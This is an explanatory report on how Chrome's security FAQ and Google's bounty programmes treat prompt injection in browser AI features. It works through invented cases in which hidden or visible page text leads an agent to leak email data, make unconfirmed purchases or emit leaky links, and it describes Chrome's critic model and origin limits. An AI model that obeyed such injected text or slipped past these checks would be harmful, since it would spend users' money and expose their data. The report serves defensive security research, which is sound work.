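# Prompt injection in browser AI features: what qualifies for a security bug bounty

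## How browser bug bounties work and what prompt injection is

Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction even though the user did not give that instruction. Browsers now have AI features that read web pages, and some of these features also click, type and sign in for the user, so anyone who writes a page can try to steer them. A researcher who finds a page that does this can report it to the browser's vendor and may earn a reward under the vendor's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid vulnerability reports. Whether the vendor pays depends first on the programme's scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw it accepts reports on.

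Bug bounties are older than browser AI features. Vendors wrote most of their bounty rules for flaws in ordinary code and have since had to fit prompt injection into them. Google, which calls its bounties Vulnerability Reward Programs (VRPs), paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google will now pay up to $1.5 million*.

### From report to payment

Suppose a researcher builds a web page that can read data from another site in Chrome. She reports the bug through Google's Bug Hunters site. *Life of a Security Issue*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, describes what happens next. At first, only she and a few staff who need access can see the report. The report has to be "actionable", which Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* defines as having enough evidence, such as a minimal test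 page and steps to reproduce, for someone else to confirm the bug. If two people find the same bug, only the first actionable report can earn a reward. She also gets no reward if one of Google's own fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until it breaks, finds the bug within 48 hours of her report.

The vendor then triages the report, checking whether it is real, in scope and new, and how severe the flaw is. At Chrome, a security engineer on rotation used to do most of this by hand, spending 5 to 30 minutes or more on each report. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the team had already received more bug reports by March 2026 than in all of 2025, and it has moved much of the work to a mix of fixed rules and AI. The new system first discards spam, duplicates and anything that does not clearly describe a Chrome security vulnerability. It then runs the researcher's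 demonstration, adds details such as the severity, and routes the bug to a developer. A report about an AI feature can therefore be rejected as out of scope before anyone has tried to reproduce it.

Severity depends on what the flaw gives an attacker. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* have four levels:

| Level | What an attacker gains | Example | Target for getting the fix to users |
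|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (S0) | Reading or writing anything on the computer with the user's full privileges | A web page that reads arbitrary local files | Under 30 days |
| High (S1) | Acting as another website, or reading its data | A full bypass of the same-origin policy | Under 60 days |
| Medium (S2) | Reading or changing limited amounts of information | A same-origin bypass that needs several preconditions | No fixed number of days |
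| Low (S3) | Little, because of extreme mitigating factors or very narrow scope | A page that draws over the browser's own interface | No fixed number of days |

The researcher's bug is rated High if it works on any site and Medium if it needs special circumstances. If the attack depends on unusual user behaviour, the rating normally drops one level. If it depends on behaviour that no realistic user would show, Chromium generally treats the flaw as a functional bug, which earns no bounty. Other scales can rate the same flaw differently. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-13021* describes a same-origin bypass in Chrome that Chromium rated High. The flaw scored only 4.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the common industry scale, because the CVSS entry lists a small loss of confidentiality and no other damage.

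A developer then writes the fix and a test to catch the bug if it returns. The report goes to the reward panel only after the fix has landed. The panel weighs the bug's severity and impact, the quality of the report and any patch the researcher proposed. This order works less well for prompt injection, which may have no complete fix, than for bugs that a code change can remove.

Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026) lists Chrome's current rewards. The base reward for memory corruption, the classic browser flaw in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, rose fourfold to $2,000. The most serious demonstrations of memory corruption can earn up to $20,000, as can high-impact escapes from the sandbox (the barrier that contains browser components) by other means. Medium-severity flaws that do not involve memory earn a flat $2,000 if the report includes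 a fix or leads directly to one. Vendors also change the reward categories for conventional bugs. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), for example, restricts Firefox's top "sandbox escape" reward to attacks that compromise the browser's parent process.

Google pays within one to two weeks of the panel's decision, once the researcher has enrolled in its payment system. When the fix ships in the stable version of Chrome, the bug gets a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the release notes credit the researcher if she wishes. Chromium makes most reports public fourteen weeks after the fix. Google's main programme, which covers its other products, has been less open, but in *Expanding Transparency* Google commits it to publishing reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more. A researcher who publishes before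 the fix without giving reasonable notice usually forfeits the reward.

### Threat models and security boundaries

To decide during triage whether a report describes a vulnerability, the vendor needs a threat model, which is a statement of which attackers the product defends against and which it does not. Chrome's threat model includes malicious websites but excludes a person who has logged in to the user's computer as the user. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* explains that no application could seriously defend against such a person, because they can replace the program files, read everything and change any setting.

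Within the threat model, a security boundary is a separation the vendor promises to enforce, so any way across it is a vulnerability. A guardrail makes bad behaviour less likely, but the vendor does not promise that it will always hold. Chrome's Safe Browsing service, which warns users away from known malicious sites, shows that this distinction predates AI features. If a malicious site is missing from the list, Chromium does not count that as a security bug, since nobody can list every bad site. If a listed site bypasses the red warning page without the user's involvement, that is a security bug. The user may end up on the same harmful page in both cases, but the vendor promises the warning only for sites on the list.

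The browser's best-known boundary is the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading or controlling another's content. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define the origin of a web page *w* as three parts of its address:

*o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w))*

The scheme is the protocol, such as http or https, the host is the site's name, and the port is a number that identifies a service on that host. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. Pages in different folders of one site can therefore share an origin, but the encrypted and unencrypted versions of the same page do not, and adding "www" to a host name also changes the origin. When the browser loads a page, it labels the page's scripts and data with the page's origin. A script on one page may read another page's data only if the two origins match. Without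 this check, any site a user visited could read her webmail in another tab.

The same-origin policy restricts software but not users. A user who copies her address from one site and pastes it into another has moved data across origins, but this is not a security problem because she did it knowingly and by choice. A browser agent, an AI feature that can act in the browser as well as answer questions, fits neither case well because it is software that copies and pastes on the user's behalf.

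### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. When someone asks an AI feature to summarise a page, the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page's text into one sequence. The model has no separate channels for the instructions it should follow and the text it should only process.

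Older systems had the same weakness. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) compares it to a telephone network that carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling the right tone. A 1980s standard fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for data such as a name. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command.

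David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the fix for SQL injection to work for prompt injection. A database engine processes commands and data differently, so developers can enforce the separation. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritize the user's instructions, mark which passages came from outside, or scan pages for suspicious text, but in his view these methods all try to impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks. He prefers to call the model a "confusable deputy", after an old term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its powers. If he is right, the damage an injection can do depends on what the model is able to do.

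### Who writes the text and who is harmed

Three things that can look alike on screen differ in the source of the text.

| | Who writes the text | How it reaches the model | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | The user | The user enters it | Usually nobody |
| Jailbreak | The user, or someone whose prompt the user borrows | The user enters it | Usually no other user; the model breaks its content rules in the user's own session |
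| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | The model reads it in a page, an email or an embedded frame | The user for whom the model is working |

Security writers call it direct prompt injection when a user's own typing overrides the developer's instructions. A jailbreak of this kind may produce offensive or dangerous text, which is a real problem for the vendor, but the user asked for that text and no outsider has gained control of someone else's browser. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the victim's model reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

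If an attacker persuades a user to paste a prompt that the attacker wrote, the attack doesn't fit neatly into any single row of the table. The harm resembles that of an indirect injection, but Chrome's AI features trust the text as the user's own request.

### Three kinds of AI feature

The simplest AI feature summarises the page the user is viewing. It reads one page and returns text, so an injection can distort the summary but has few other ways to do harm.

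A feature that reads several tabs combines material from different origins in one sequence. Wang and Chen's group point out that what the model read on one page stays in its interaction history, the record of requests, observations and replies, after the user moves to another page. That data could then leak to the wrong site if there is a way to send it. One way is through a web address that the model writes, because the address itself can contain private information. Parker (2025) reports in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Chrome restricts model-written addresses to known public ones for this reason.

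The most powerful browser AI features act on sites where the user has logged in. Parker, of the Chrome security team, warns that an attacker who controlled an unrestricted agent could effectively bypass the separation between sites. Chrome's design therefore divides origins into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. A component that never sees page content decides which origins a task needs. In December 2025, the first version tracked only the origins where the agent could click and type. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) found that designs varied widely across seven browsers. In the least restrictive ones, a site that succeeded in a prompt injection could use the agent to take content from other sites or forge the user's actions there. According to the University of Washington, where Roesner and Kohlbrenner work,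 Firefox's AI Mode was the least risky of the seven and also the most limited.

### A shopping page

A user shopping for a T-shirt might open a product page where one of the customer reviews is addressed to AI agents instead of shoppers. The shop's owner did not write the review, and anyone with an account can post one. Parker lists user reviews as one place an injection can appear, along with malicious sites and third-party frames.

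In the first version of the story, she asks for a summary of the reviews, and it praises a different brand that hardly any reviewer mentioned. She might spend money because of it. But no data has left her browser, and she can still read the page herself. A page's content is also supposed to influence its summary, and shops had false reviews long before AI summaries existed.

In the second version, she has also shared her webmail tab with the agent so that it can look for a discount code. The agent includes her email address in a question it posts to the seller. This moves data from the mail site's origin to the shop's, which the same-origin policy is designed to stop scripts from doing. If the agent had found the address on her account page at the shop, it would have leaked to the same people without crossing an origin. If she had asked the agent to fill in an order form, sending the address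 would have been part of the task. Data can also leak without an attacker. Wang and colleagues describe how an agent asked to summarise a page, and to write the summary into a text box there, can copy in private material from an embedded frame that belongs to another site.

In the third version, the agent is logged in to the shop, adds a second shirt to the cart and pays for it. This is the plainest harm of the three because she has lost money. Yet the review, the cart and the checkout may all share one origin, in which case the same-origin policy would not block the purchase. A request for confirmation should have prevented it. Parker writes that before a purchase Chrome's agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or hand the step to the user. He is firmer about stored passwords, writing that the model has no direct access to them. Whether the unwanted purchase counts as a vulnerability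 depends on whether that pause is a boundary or a guardrail, not on how much she lost.

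## What Chrome's security FAQ counts as a vulnerability in AI features

Google's published rules for cases like the unwanted shirt are in the "AI Features" section of Chromium's security FAQ. The section has a short preface and nine entries, each answering a kind of report that a researcher might send. It covers Gemini Live in Chrome, the "Help me write" tool, the assistants in Chrome's developer tools, and models that work in the background, for example to block unwanted notifications.

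By default, according to the FAQ's preface, "Chrome does not treat misleading, misaligned or unsafe model output as a vulnerability." Chromium asks people who see such output to use the feature's own feedback buttons, so these complaints fall outside the bug bounty.

### Prompts the user enters

Chromium rejects every report of a jailbreak, a prompt that makes an AI feature produce inappropriate output, because the guardrails on that output "do not form a security boundary". This applies regardless of how new the method is or how offensive the text is. The statement covers only guardrails that keep output "safe and reasonable", so it does not settle whether bypassing other protections, such as the pause before a purchase, counts as a vulnerability.

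A user may also get a feature to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or give access to the services behind it. If the feature runs on Google's servers, Chromium accepts that this could be a valid abuse report but does not count it as a Chrome bug. Reports go to Google's Abuse VRP or the main Google VRP, depending on severity. Chromium doesn't explain further, but the flaw would presumably be on Google's servers, where a browser update could not fix it. The entry groups the two findings together, although a leaked system prompt may show little more than how Google words its instructions, while access to internal services could expose much more. It has no rule for features whose model runs on the user's computer.

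The most debatable of these rules covers harmful prompts that users enter themselves. If an attacker posts a "time-saving prompt" on a forum and it leaks the data of a user who pastes it into Chrome's assistant, Chromium does not treat this as a vulnerability, even though the attacker tricked her into using it. AI features treat anything a user enters by typing, voice or any other Chrome input as trusted, and many people copy and paste text and addresses in normal use. Chrome similarly lets users knowingly run scripts on a page from the address bar.

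This rule has practical reasons behind it. People paste so often that a browser which treated every paste as a possible attack would be tiresome to use, and the text alone often does not show whether the user understands it. The drawback is that the rule leaves people who paste a long prompt without reading it at risk.

### Addresses, page content and hidden text

Three other entries cover text that reaches the model without the user entering it. One covers web addresses, including the path, parameters and fragment after the site's name. Anyone who writes a link can choose these parts. Another covers page content, including images and frames. Chromium says both are expected to influence an AI feature's output because the feature uses them to generate it.

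Both entries end with the same test. Controlling the output is not a security issue by itself, "unless some further harm to a user can be demonstrated". The researcher must therefore show harm beyond the changed answer, rather than speculate about what a cleverer attacker might do. Similarly, Chromium asks researchers to explain the security consequences or user harm in all bounty reports, and it may close a report that describes only a theoretical bug.

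In the shopping page example, the false summary does not count as a vulnerability under this test, because only the output changed. Posting the email address to the seller could count, because data has left the browser. Buying the second shirt could also count, because the agent has spent the user's money.

The summary case is less clear if the user believes the summary and buys the wrong brand. Her lost money is a harm in the ordinary sense, but she made the purchase herself after reading a misleading answer, and the preface explicitly excludes misleading output. Chromium would most likely reject this report too.

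The test also requires harm to "a user". If a shop plants text that makes the assistant call a rival's shirts shoddy, the main victim is the rival, who may not use Chrome's AI features. The rival has no grounds for a security report under either entry.

The entry on invisible content covers text that software can read but people cannot see. Such text can be too small to read, the same colour as the background or outside the visible area. Chrome's AI features may detect it, remove it or give it less weight, but Chromium does not count a failure to do so as a vulnerability, "as it is impossible to do so in all cases". Ordinary pages also hide text for good reasons, for example in menus that open on a click and in descriptions for blind users.

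Hiding the text makes little difference under Chromium's rules, even though it can look like proof of bad intent. A visible review that makes the agent pay for something may qualify, while a hidden sentence that changes a summary does not. The invisible-content entry does not repeat the further-harm test, so on its own it could seem to rule out hidden text whatever it does. But the entry on harmful actions covers page content in general, so hidden text that triggers a payment should fall under that entry.

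### Harmful actions and the word "may"

In the FAQ's entry on harmful actions, Chromium writes that indirect prompt injections which cause unintended actions or leak information "may be considered security issues". It asks researchers to report them, with a recording and the files they used, but doesn't promise to treat them as security issues. Chromium is much more definite about what it excludes. For example, it says that a prompt that defeats the output guardrails "is not a security issue in Chrome".

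The entry does not make clear which actions count. Its heading refers to "harmful actions", but its text refers to "unintended actions", which is a broader category. If an agent opens an extra tab because of instructions on a web page, the action is unintended, but it is hard to identify anyone it harmed. The further-harm test probably applies here too, and if so, opening the tab is not enough to qualify as a vulnerability.

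The entry also doesn't specify how sensitive leaked information must be to qualify. A leak could expose a user's email address or only the name of the product she is viewing. Elsewhere in the FAQ, Chromium classes privacy problems such as leaks from Incognito mode as functional bugs, which earn no reward. The entry doesn't specify how often an attack must work either, although a model may follow an injected instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next.

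Google's reward rules narrow the question of user consent. According to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025), the breaches that Google pays for include indirect prompt injections that let an attacker:

- carry out rogue actions (changes to the victim's account or data) without confirmation
- take sensitive data without an effective opportunity for the user to approve
- bypass a mitigation that should ideally have stopped the attack

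On this reading, the second shirt qualifies if a review made the agent buy it and Chrome never asked the user to confirm. Google lists the unconfirmed action itself among breaches of its security boundaries, so what happened to the user matters more than what the failed protection is called. Parker's description of Chrome's confirmations as "guardrails against both model mistakes and adversarial input" might otherwise suggest that a missing confirmation is no more reportable than a jailbreak.

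Rewarding a mitigation bypass is harder to reconcile with the FAQ. Removing hidden text is a mitigation, yet Chromium does not accept a failure to remove it as a vulnerability. The two rules are consistent if the reward requires an attack that affects the user. Parker describes a classifier that checks each page for injections and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that can veto the agent's proposed actions. The critic receives only metadata about an action, not unfiltered page content, so that a page cannot influence it directly. If an injection gets past the classifier but the critic blocks the action, the researcher has bypassed one defence without affecting the user, and the FAQ's test is not met. If the action goes through, the researcher can show both a bypass and a harm.

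The word "may" leaves Chromium room to judge unforeseen cases, which is reasonable for features this new. But a researcher can spend days on a demonstration without knowing whether it will count.

### A leak that needs one click

The hardest entry to apply concerns attacks that use links to leak private information. Page content leads the AI feature to put a link in its answer, and the link's address contains the private information. The information leaks only if the user clicks the link, because her browser then sends it to whoever runs the destination site.

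Chromium plays down the risk from links in AI features for two reasons. First, Chrome limits where AI features can navigate and requires a user action before following links that could leak information, which should prevent "scalable or targeted attacks". Second, web pages can already supply links and redirect visitors without AI, so Chromium thinks a link from an AI feature adds no new attack surface.

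Chromium's comparison with ordinary links is convincing when the data comes from the attacker's own page but weak when it comes from another site. An ordinary link can carry what the page's author knows or what the page's scripts can read. But if the user has shared several tabs, clicking a link written by the model could also send the attacker text from her webmail, which the same-origin policy keeps away from the page.

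Chrome's limit on model-generated URLs may not cover links that a user clicks in an answer. Parker describes the limit as part of the agent's own navigation and does not mention such links.

The entry's wording does not settle the matter either. It explains why one-click leaks worry Chromium less but, unlike other entries, never calls its subject invalid. In the source file, Chromium labels the entry "AI-leaky-urls-can-be-reported", which suggests that these leaks can be reported. But the label is weak evidence of policy, because it is only an anchor for linking to the entry and may be left over from an earlier draft.

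Eligibility for a reward depends on whether the user had an effective opportunity to approve the leak. If the link reads "More reviews" and the private text is hidden in a long address, a user who clicks it has agreed to visit a page but probably does not know that she is sending anything. A researcher could reasonably argue that this is not effective approval. Chromium could answer that it requires a click as a protection and that the user clicked. A report would be strongest if the data came from another site and the user had no practical way to notice the leak. If the browser sends the data without a click, the entry on harmful actions applies instead of the entry on links.

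### Script in an AI panel

The last entry covers cross-site scripting (XSS), an older kind of flaw in which an attacker's code runs inside someone else's page or panel. An AI panel could be vulnerable if it displays the model's answer as web content. The answer can include code from a malicious page, and the browser runs that code if the panel fails to neutralise it.

Chromium's rule is that output surfaces should sanitise both their inputs and "transformed outputs". Sanitising the page alone would not be enough, because a model rewrites its input and could turn text that looked harmless on the page into working code in the answer.

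This entry is not qualified by "may", and it does not require the researcher to show further harm. The fault is in ordinary code that should have cleaned the text, and developers can fix it without making the model harder to fool. The researcher must still show that page content caused the script to run. Inserting code into the panel with Chrome's developer tools is not enough, because it shows only that people can alter their own browsers.

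### A year of unchanged wording

The AI section dates from about the end of August 2025. A late-August snapshot in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, does not have it, and neither does an undated older revision from Chromium. Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome* describes how its reporter noticed the new text in Gerrit, the system Chromium's developers use to review changes. The section was live by the time that article appeared. The article shows no date, but the Ukrainian site dev.ua relayed it in *Google quietly sets new AI security rules in Chrome*, and the web address of the dev.ua piece contains what looks like a timestamp for 27 August. If that is right, the section was live by then.

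Windows Report summarizes the policy as a distinction between strange answers and harmful actions, which it says Google "treats very seriously". That wording is firmer than the FAQ's "may". The article also misdescribes the XSS entry as a rule about flawed code that the AI helps a user write, and dev.ua repeats the mistake. A researcher who relied on either article might report a bug in generated code that the entry does not cover.

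The AI entries have the same wording in Chromium's copies of the FAQ from 4 December 2025 and 13 March, 25 June and 30 August 2026, although the team revised other parts of the FAQ during that time. By June 2026, Chromium had answered a flat "No" when asked whether a detected dangling pointer (a reference to memory that the program has already released) is a security bug, and had added an entry rejecting memory corruption found only in test programs.

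The reporting instructions changed too. In March, Chromium accepted reports through a form on its issue tracker or through Google's Bug Hunters site. By 30 August, it had deprecated direct reports to the tracker. But the entry on harmful actions still contains an instruction to use the "Chrome security tracker", so someone who reads only that entry will look for the old route.

Chrome's AI features also changed more than the FAQ's text did. Parker's post on the agent's defences appeared on 8 December 2025, four days after the December copy of the FAQ. The agent's limits on origins, its critic model and its confirmations all affect whether an unwanted action breaches a boundary, but none of the FAQ's AI entries mentions them. Researchers have to read the FAQ together with Parker's post and the reward rules to learn what protections the agent is meant to have.

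Some of the FAQ's wording is also imprecise. The entry on web addresses says that "page content" will influence the output, apparently because someone copied the sentence from the next entry. The entry on jailbreaks uses "guardrails" first and "guidelines" later for the same thing. Neither slip changes what counts as a vulnerability, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on a single word.

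### Eight reports, sorted

The reports in this table are invented. "Accepted" means Chromium may treat the report as a security issue, but it does not guarantee a reward.

| Report | Entry that decides it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A user persuades "Help me write" to produce an insulting poem | Prompts that cause inappropriate output | Rejected; use the feedback buttons |
| A user gets a Google-hosted assistant to print its system prompt | System prompts and backend services | Redirected to the Abuse VRP or Google VRP |
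| A forum post tricks readers into pasting a prompt that leaks their calendar | Prompts that leak information or cause actions | Rejected |
| Extra words at the end of a link make a news summary finish with an advert | Web addresses | Rejected unless the researcher shows further harm |
| Hidden text on a recipe page makes the assistant recommend one brand of pan | Invisible page content | Rejected |
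| A comment on a shop's page makes the agent change the user's delivery address without asking her | Harmful actions | Accepted |
| An article makes the assistant's panel run the attacker's script | XSS | Accepted |
| A page makes the assistant offer a link that contains a line from the user's email, which leaks if she clicks | Links that leak information | Probably rejected, but open to argument |

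Small changes to the facts can change a report's outcome. The calendar leak would fall under harmful actions if the assistant found the same prompt on a web page the user had asked it to read, because the user would not have entered the instruction. The recipe page would qualify if its hidden text made the agent order the pan without asking. The changed delivery address would be a weak report if Chrome had shown the user the new address and she had approved it.

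### Cases between the entries

Chromium treats audio that Chrome users supply as trusted, but the FAQ entry does not address audio that the microphone picks up from a web page. A video on the page could play a spoken instruction, which would arrive through a trusted input even though the user had not supplied it. This should count as an indirect injection by the logic of the pasting rule, which depends on the user supplying the text.

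Chromium expects content in frames to influence AI output, so a third-party advert that changes a summary is not a vulnerability by itself. However, Parker writes that the agent is designed so that the model will not see a frame whose origin is outside the permitted set. If an advert from outside that set reaches the model anyway and alters one sentence, the researcher has found a failure in what Parker presents as a security boundary, but the FAQ's test would probably reject the report because it shows no harm. A careful researcher would therefore try to show that the same gap can expose private data or cause the agent to take an action.

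Accidents are even harder to classify. With no attacker involved, an agent might misread an order form and buy two shirts, or copy private material from one site's frame into another site's text box, as in the example from Wang and colleagues. The user suffers the same loss as in an attack, but the harmful-actions entry covers indirect prompt injections, and these accidents involve none. The mistaken purchase looks like misaligned output, which users should report through the feedback buttons. The copied data is harder to dismiss because it has crossed between origins. A researcher might do better to report it as a failure of the agent's origin limits, which should hold whether or not there is an attacker.

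## What Google pays for, and which programme takes the report

Google runs several bounty programmes, and a finding that meets the FAQ's test must still fit one that pays for it. Since 2023, Google has moved AI findings from one programme to another, introduced a reward for breaches of Chrome's agent, and cut and then partly restored Chrome's standard payments.

### The criteria of 2023

Google (2023) published its first detailed criteria for AI bug reports in October 2023 and added them to the Abuse VRP, its bounty for ways to misuse Google's products. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. One example is changing a business's rating on Google Maps with many fake reviews. According to Google, a security vulnerability requires a fix, while an abuse risk is often inherent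 in the feature and calls for protections against misuse at scale. Prompt injection fits the description of an abuse risk fairly well, since a page's text has to influence a model for the model to summarise the page.

Four of the criteria concern prompts:

| Finding | Google's position in 2023 |
|---|---|
| An injection that is invisible to the victim and changes the victim's account or assets | In scope |
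| An injection into a tool whose response feeds decisions that directly affect victims | In scope |
| Extraction of the system prompt | In scope only if the prompt contains sensitive information |
| A jailbreak, or misleading or false output, in the researcher's own session | Out of scope |

Google made the last exclusion because it already had a separate channel for complaints about content. It also excluded anything harmful that people could already do with other tools. Chromium later made a similar argument that links from an AI feature add no new attack surface.

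These criteria fit the shopping page poorly. The second shirt costs the victim money, but the review that caused the purchase was in plain view, so the injection was not literally "invisible". Google may have meant an attack that the victim does not notice. The leaked email address is harder to place, because none of the four criteria mentions theft of the user's data. A researcher would have had to rely on a general clause that accepted any bug clearly meeting the programme's ordinary standard. The false summary might even have qualified, since the shopper uses it to make a decision that affects her, but the criterion on such decisions seems meant for tools that make decisions about people, such as one that ranks job applicants.

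The condition on system prompts adds a detail missing from Chromium's FAQ, which puts leaked system prompts in the same category as access to internal services. Under the 2023 criteria, a leaked prompt that showed only how Google words its instructions would not have earned a reward.

For abuse findings, Google set the reward by rating the attack's impact and probability as high, medium or low. The top reward was $13,337. An attack rated medium on both earned $1,337, and one rated low on both earned only a credit in Google's hall of fame. The probability rating reflected what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to discover the attack. A silent leak could therefore earn more than an unwanted purchase that appears on the victim's next bank statement.

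In its first year, Google's AI bug bounty received over 140 reports on the company's generative AI products and paid more than $50,000 in rewards, or roughly $360 a report, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one report in six led a product team to add a mitigation, which Google described as similar to the rate across its bounties. In April 2025, Google held an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo, which brought in more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 a report, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Invited specialists are not typical reporters, so the higher average is a poor guide to what an ordinary researcher could expect.

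Researchers had earned over $430,000 for AI findings by October 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Payouts from the first year and the Tokyo event alone add up to more than that, so Google must have counted some of the money differently. The Tokyo event probably accounts for most of the total.

### A separate programme for AI

Google announced its AI VRP on 6 October 2025 and moved AI findings there from the Abuse VRP. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported Google's acknowledgement that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear". The programme covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or another generative AI system is integral. An ordinary server bug affecting a chatbot's website would presumably belong elsewhere.

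The AI VRP has eight categories, which Google labels S1, S2 and A1 to A6. According to TechRadar, S1, the most serious, covers rogue actions that have a clear effect on the victim's security. The 2023 criteria also required the injection to be invisible, but S1 as described does not. The case of the second shirt therefore matches S1 better than it matched the old criteria, at least if the shop is a Google product. Theft of sensitive data now has its own category, so researchers no longer need to rely on the general clause for it.

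Google sorts its products into three tiers, from flagship to standard to "other". The flagship tier includes Search, the Gemini apps and Workspace (Google's office tools). Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists AI Studio, the coding tool Jules, the less central Workspace apps and various AI integrations among the remaining eligible products.

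Google can pay $20,000 for a report of a rogue action in a flagship product and $15,000 for one in a standard product, according to SecurityWeek. Reports of sensitive data theft can earn $15,000 in either tier and $10,000 in the "other" tier. Lesser findings, such as ways to aid phishing or steal a model, earn up to $5,000. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise the top reward to $30,000.

One panel now reviews all of these reports and pays the highest amount that either the security table or the abuse table allows, so choosing the wrong category should cost researchers less. Previously, a researcher could reasonably worry that calling a leak an "abuse risk" would cap the reward at $13,337.

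### Whether the AI programme pays for prompt injection

Press accounts of the launch seem to disagree about whether the programme covers prompt injection. TechRadar lists it among the covered vulnerabilities, while SecurityWeek reported that Google excludes it as a content issue.

Google's examples of qualifying bugs largely resolve the conflict. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* relays two. In one, an indirect injection makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, an injection makes a model summarise all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker's account. Both attacks use prompt injection, but the programme would pay for the first as a rogue action and the second as data theft.

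Google's main reward categories describe the results of an attack, whereas prompt injection is a method. A researcher who shows only that injected text changed the model's answer has found a content issue, which earns nothing. If the same text unlocks a door, the finding belongs in S1. The exclusion also makes sense for direct prompt injection, in which the user types the override and sees the result in their own session. In 2023, Google had already excluded misleading output in a researcher's own session.

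On this reading, the AI VRP and Chromium's FAQ use nearly the same test. Both require harm to someone else, and control over the model's output doesn't count. The AI VRP is more specific about which harms qualify and sets a reward for each.

### The reward for Chrome's agent

In the post of 8 December 2025 on the agent's defences, Parker wrote that Google had updated the Chrome VRP's guidelines to cover agentic features and would pay up to $20,000 for serious vulnerabilities that demonstrate "breaches in the security boundaries". According to Google's review of 2025, the Chrome VRP now has reward categories for problems in AI features.

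The $20,000 reward was less than Chrome had offered for comparable flaws in ordinary code. The March 2025 version of Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* set a maximum of $30,000 for a bypass of site isolation, which keeps different websites in separate processes, and $25,000 for disclosure of user information. Parker compares an unrestricted agent under an attacker's control to a site isolation bypass, so the $20,000 and $30,000 rewards cover similar damage. The rules also reserved the full amount for bugs that needed no user interaction. If Chrome applied the same principle to its agent, a leak that needed a click would earn less than one that didn't.

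Google made the offer before most people could use the agent. In mid-January, *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) described the agent's release to preview users as still to come. Researchers may still have been able to report bugs before that release, because Chromium accepts bugs in unlaunched features, including those behind command-line flags, if the code has shipped to even a fraction of users.

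### Which of the agent's defences are boundaries

The reward depends on what counts as a security boundary, but Parker does not list the boundaries. He writes that Chrome combines "deterministic and probabilistic defenses". A deterministic defence applies a fixed rule, such as checking an address against a list, while a probabilistic defence relies on a model's judgement. Fixed rules are the better candidates for boundaries because a researcher can show that a rule failed, whereas a model's judgement will sometimes be wrong.

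The agent uses a planning model to read the page and propose the next action, such as a click. Google trains this model against known attacks and uses techniques such as spotlighting to steer it towards following user and developer instructions rather than any on the page. Parker still calls the planner "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection. Manipulating the planner alone therefore doesn't break a security guarantee, and Chrome's other defences exist to limit what a manipulated planner can do.

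The User Alignment Critic, the separate model that can veto actions, checks whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's stated goal. If the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback and the planner tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. Google based the design partly on the dual-LLM pattern, which keeps a trusted model away from untrusted text, and on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research project.

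The critic's isolation from web pages looks like a boundary, because Parker writes that the design ensures pages cannot poison it directly. Its verdicts look like a guardrail, because the critic has less context than the planner and may approve a harmful action that seems to fit the task. An attacker might also influence the critic indirectly, because the metadata it checks describes an action the planner chose after reading the attacker's page.

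Agent Origin Sets, the limits on which origins the agent may read or act on, come closest to the same-origin policy. Parker describes them under a heading about "stronger security boundaries". A gating function must approve each new origin before the planner can visit it. The browser can withhold data from origins outside the readable set, so the model never receives it. Chrome also checks whether the agent's calls to non-web tools suit the task, and treats calls that read data separately from calls that change something.

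Restricting the agent to approved origins is a security boundary, but the choice of which origins to approve may not be. When the agent navigates to a new origin, a variant of the critic model judges whether the origin is relevant, and it can get this wrong. The browser has failed to enforce its own rule if the agent types on a site that the gating function never approved. But when the gating function approves a site that the task did not need, the browser is still enforcing the rule correctly, and Parker's post leaves open whether Google would pay for a report of that mistake.

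Even perfect Origin Sets would not stop every leak between sites. In the shopping example, the user shared her webmail tab with the agent and asked it to work on the shop's site. The agent may use data from pages the user has shared and pass data to the origins where it can type. Posting her email address to the shop therefore stays within the permitted sets, and she would depend on the critic or a confirmation to prevent it. A researcher could not claim that the agent had left its permitted origins, but could still argue that she had no effective opportunity to approve the leak, which is one of the breaches Google pays for.

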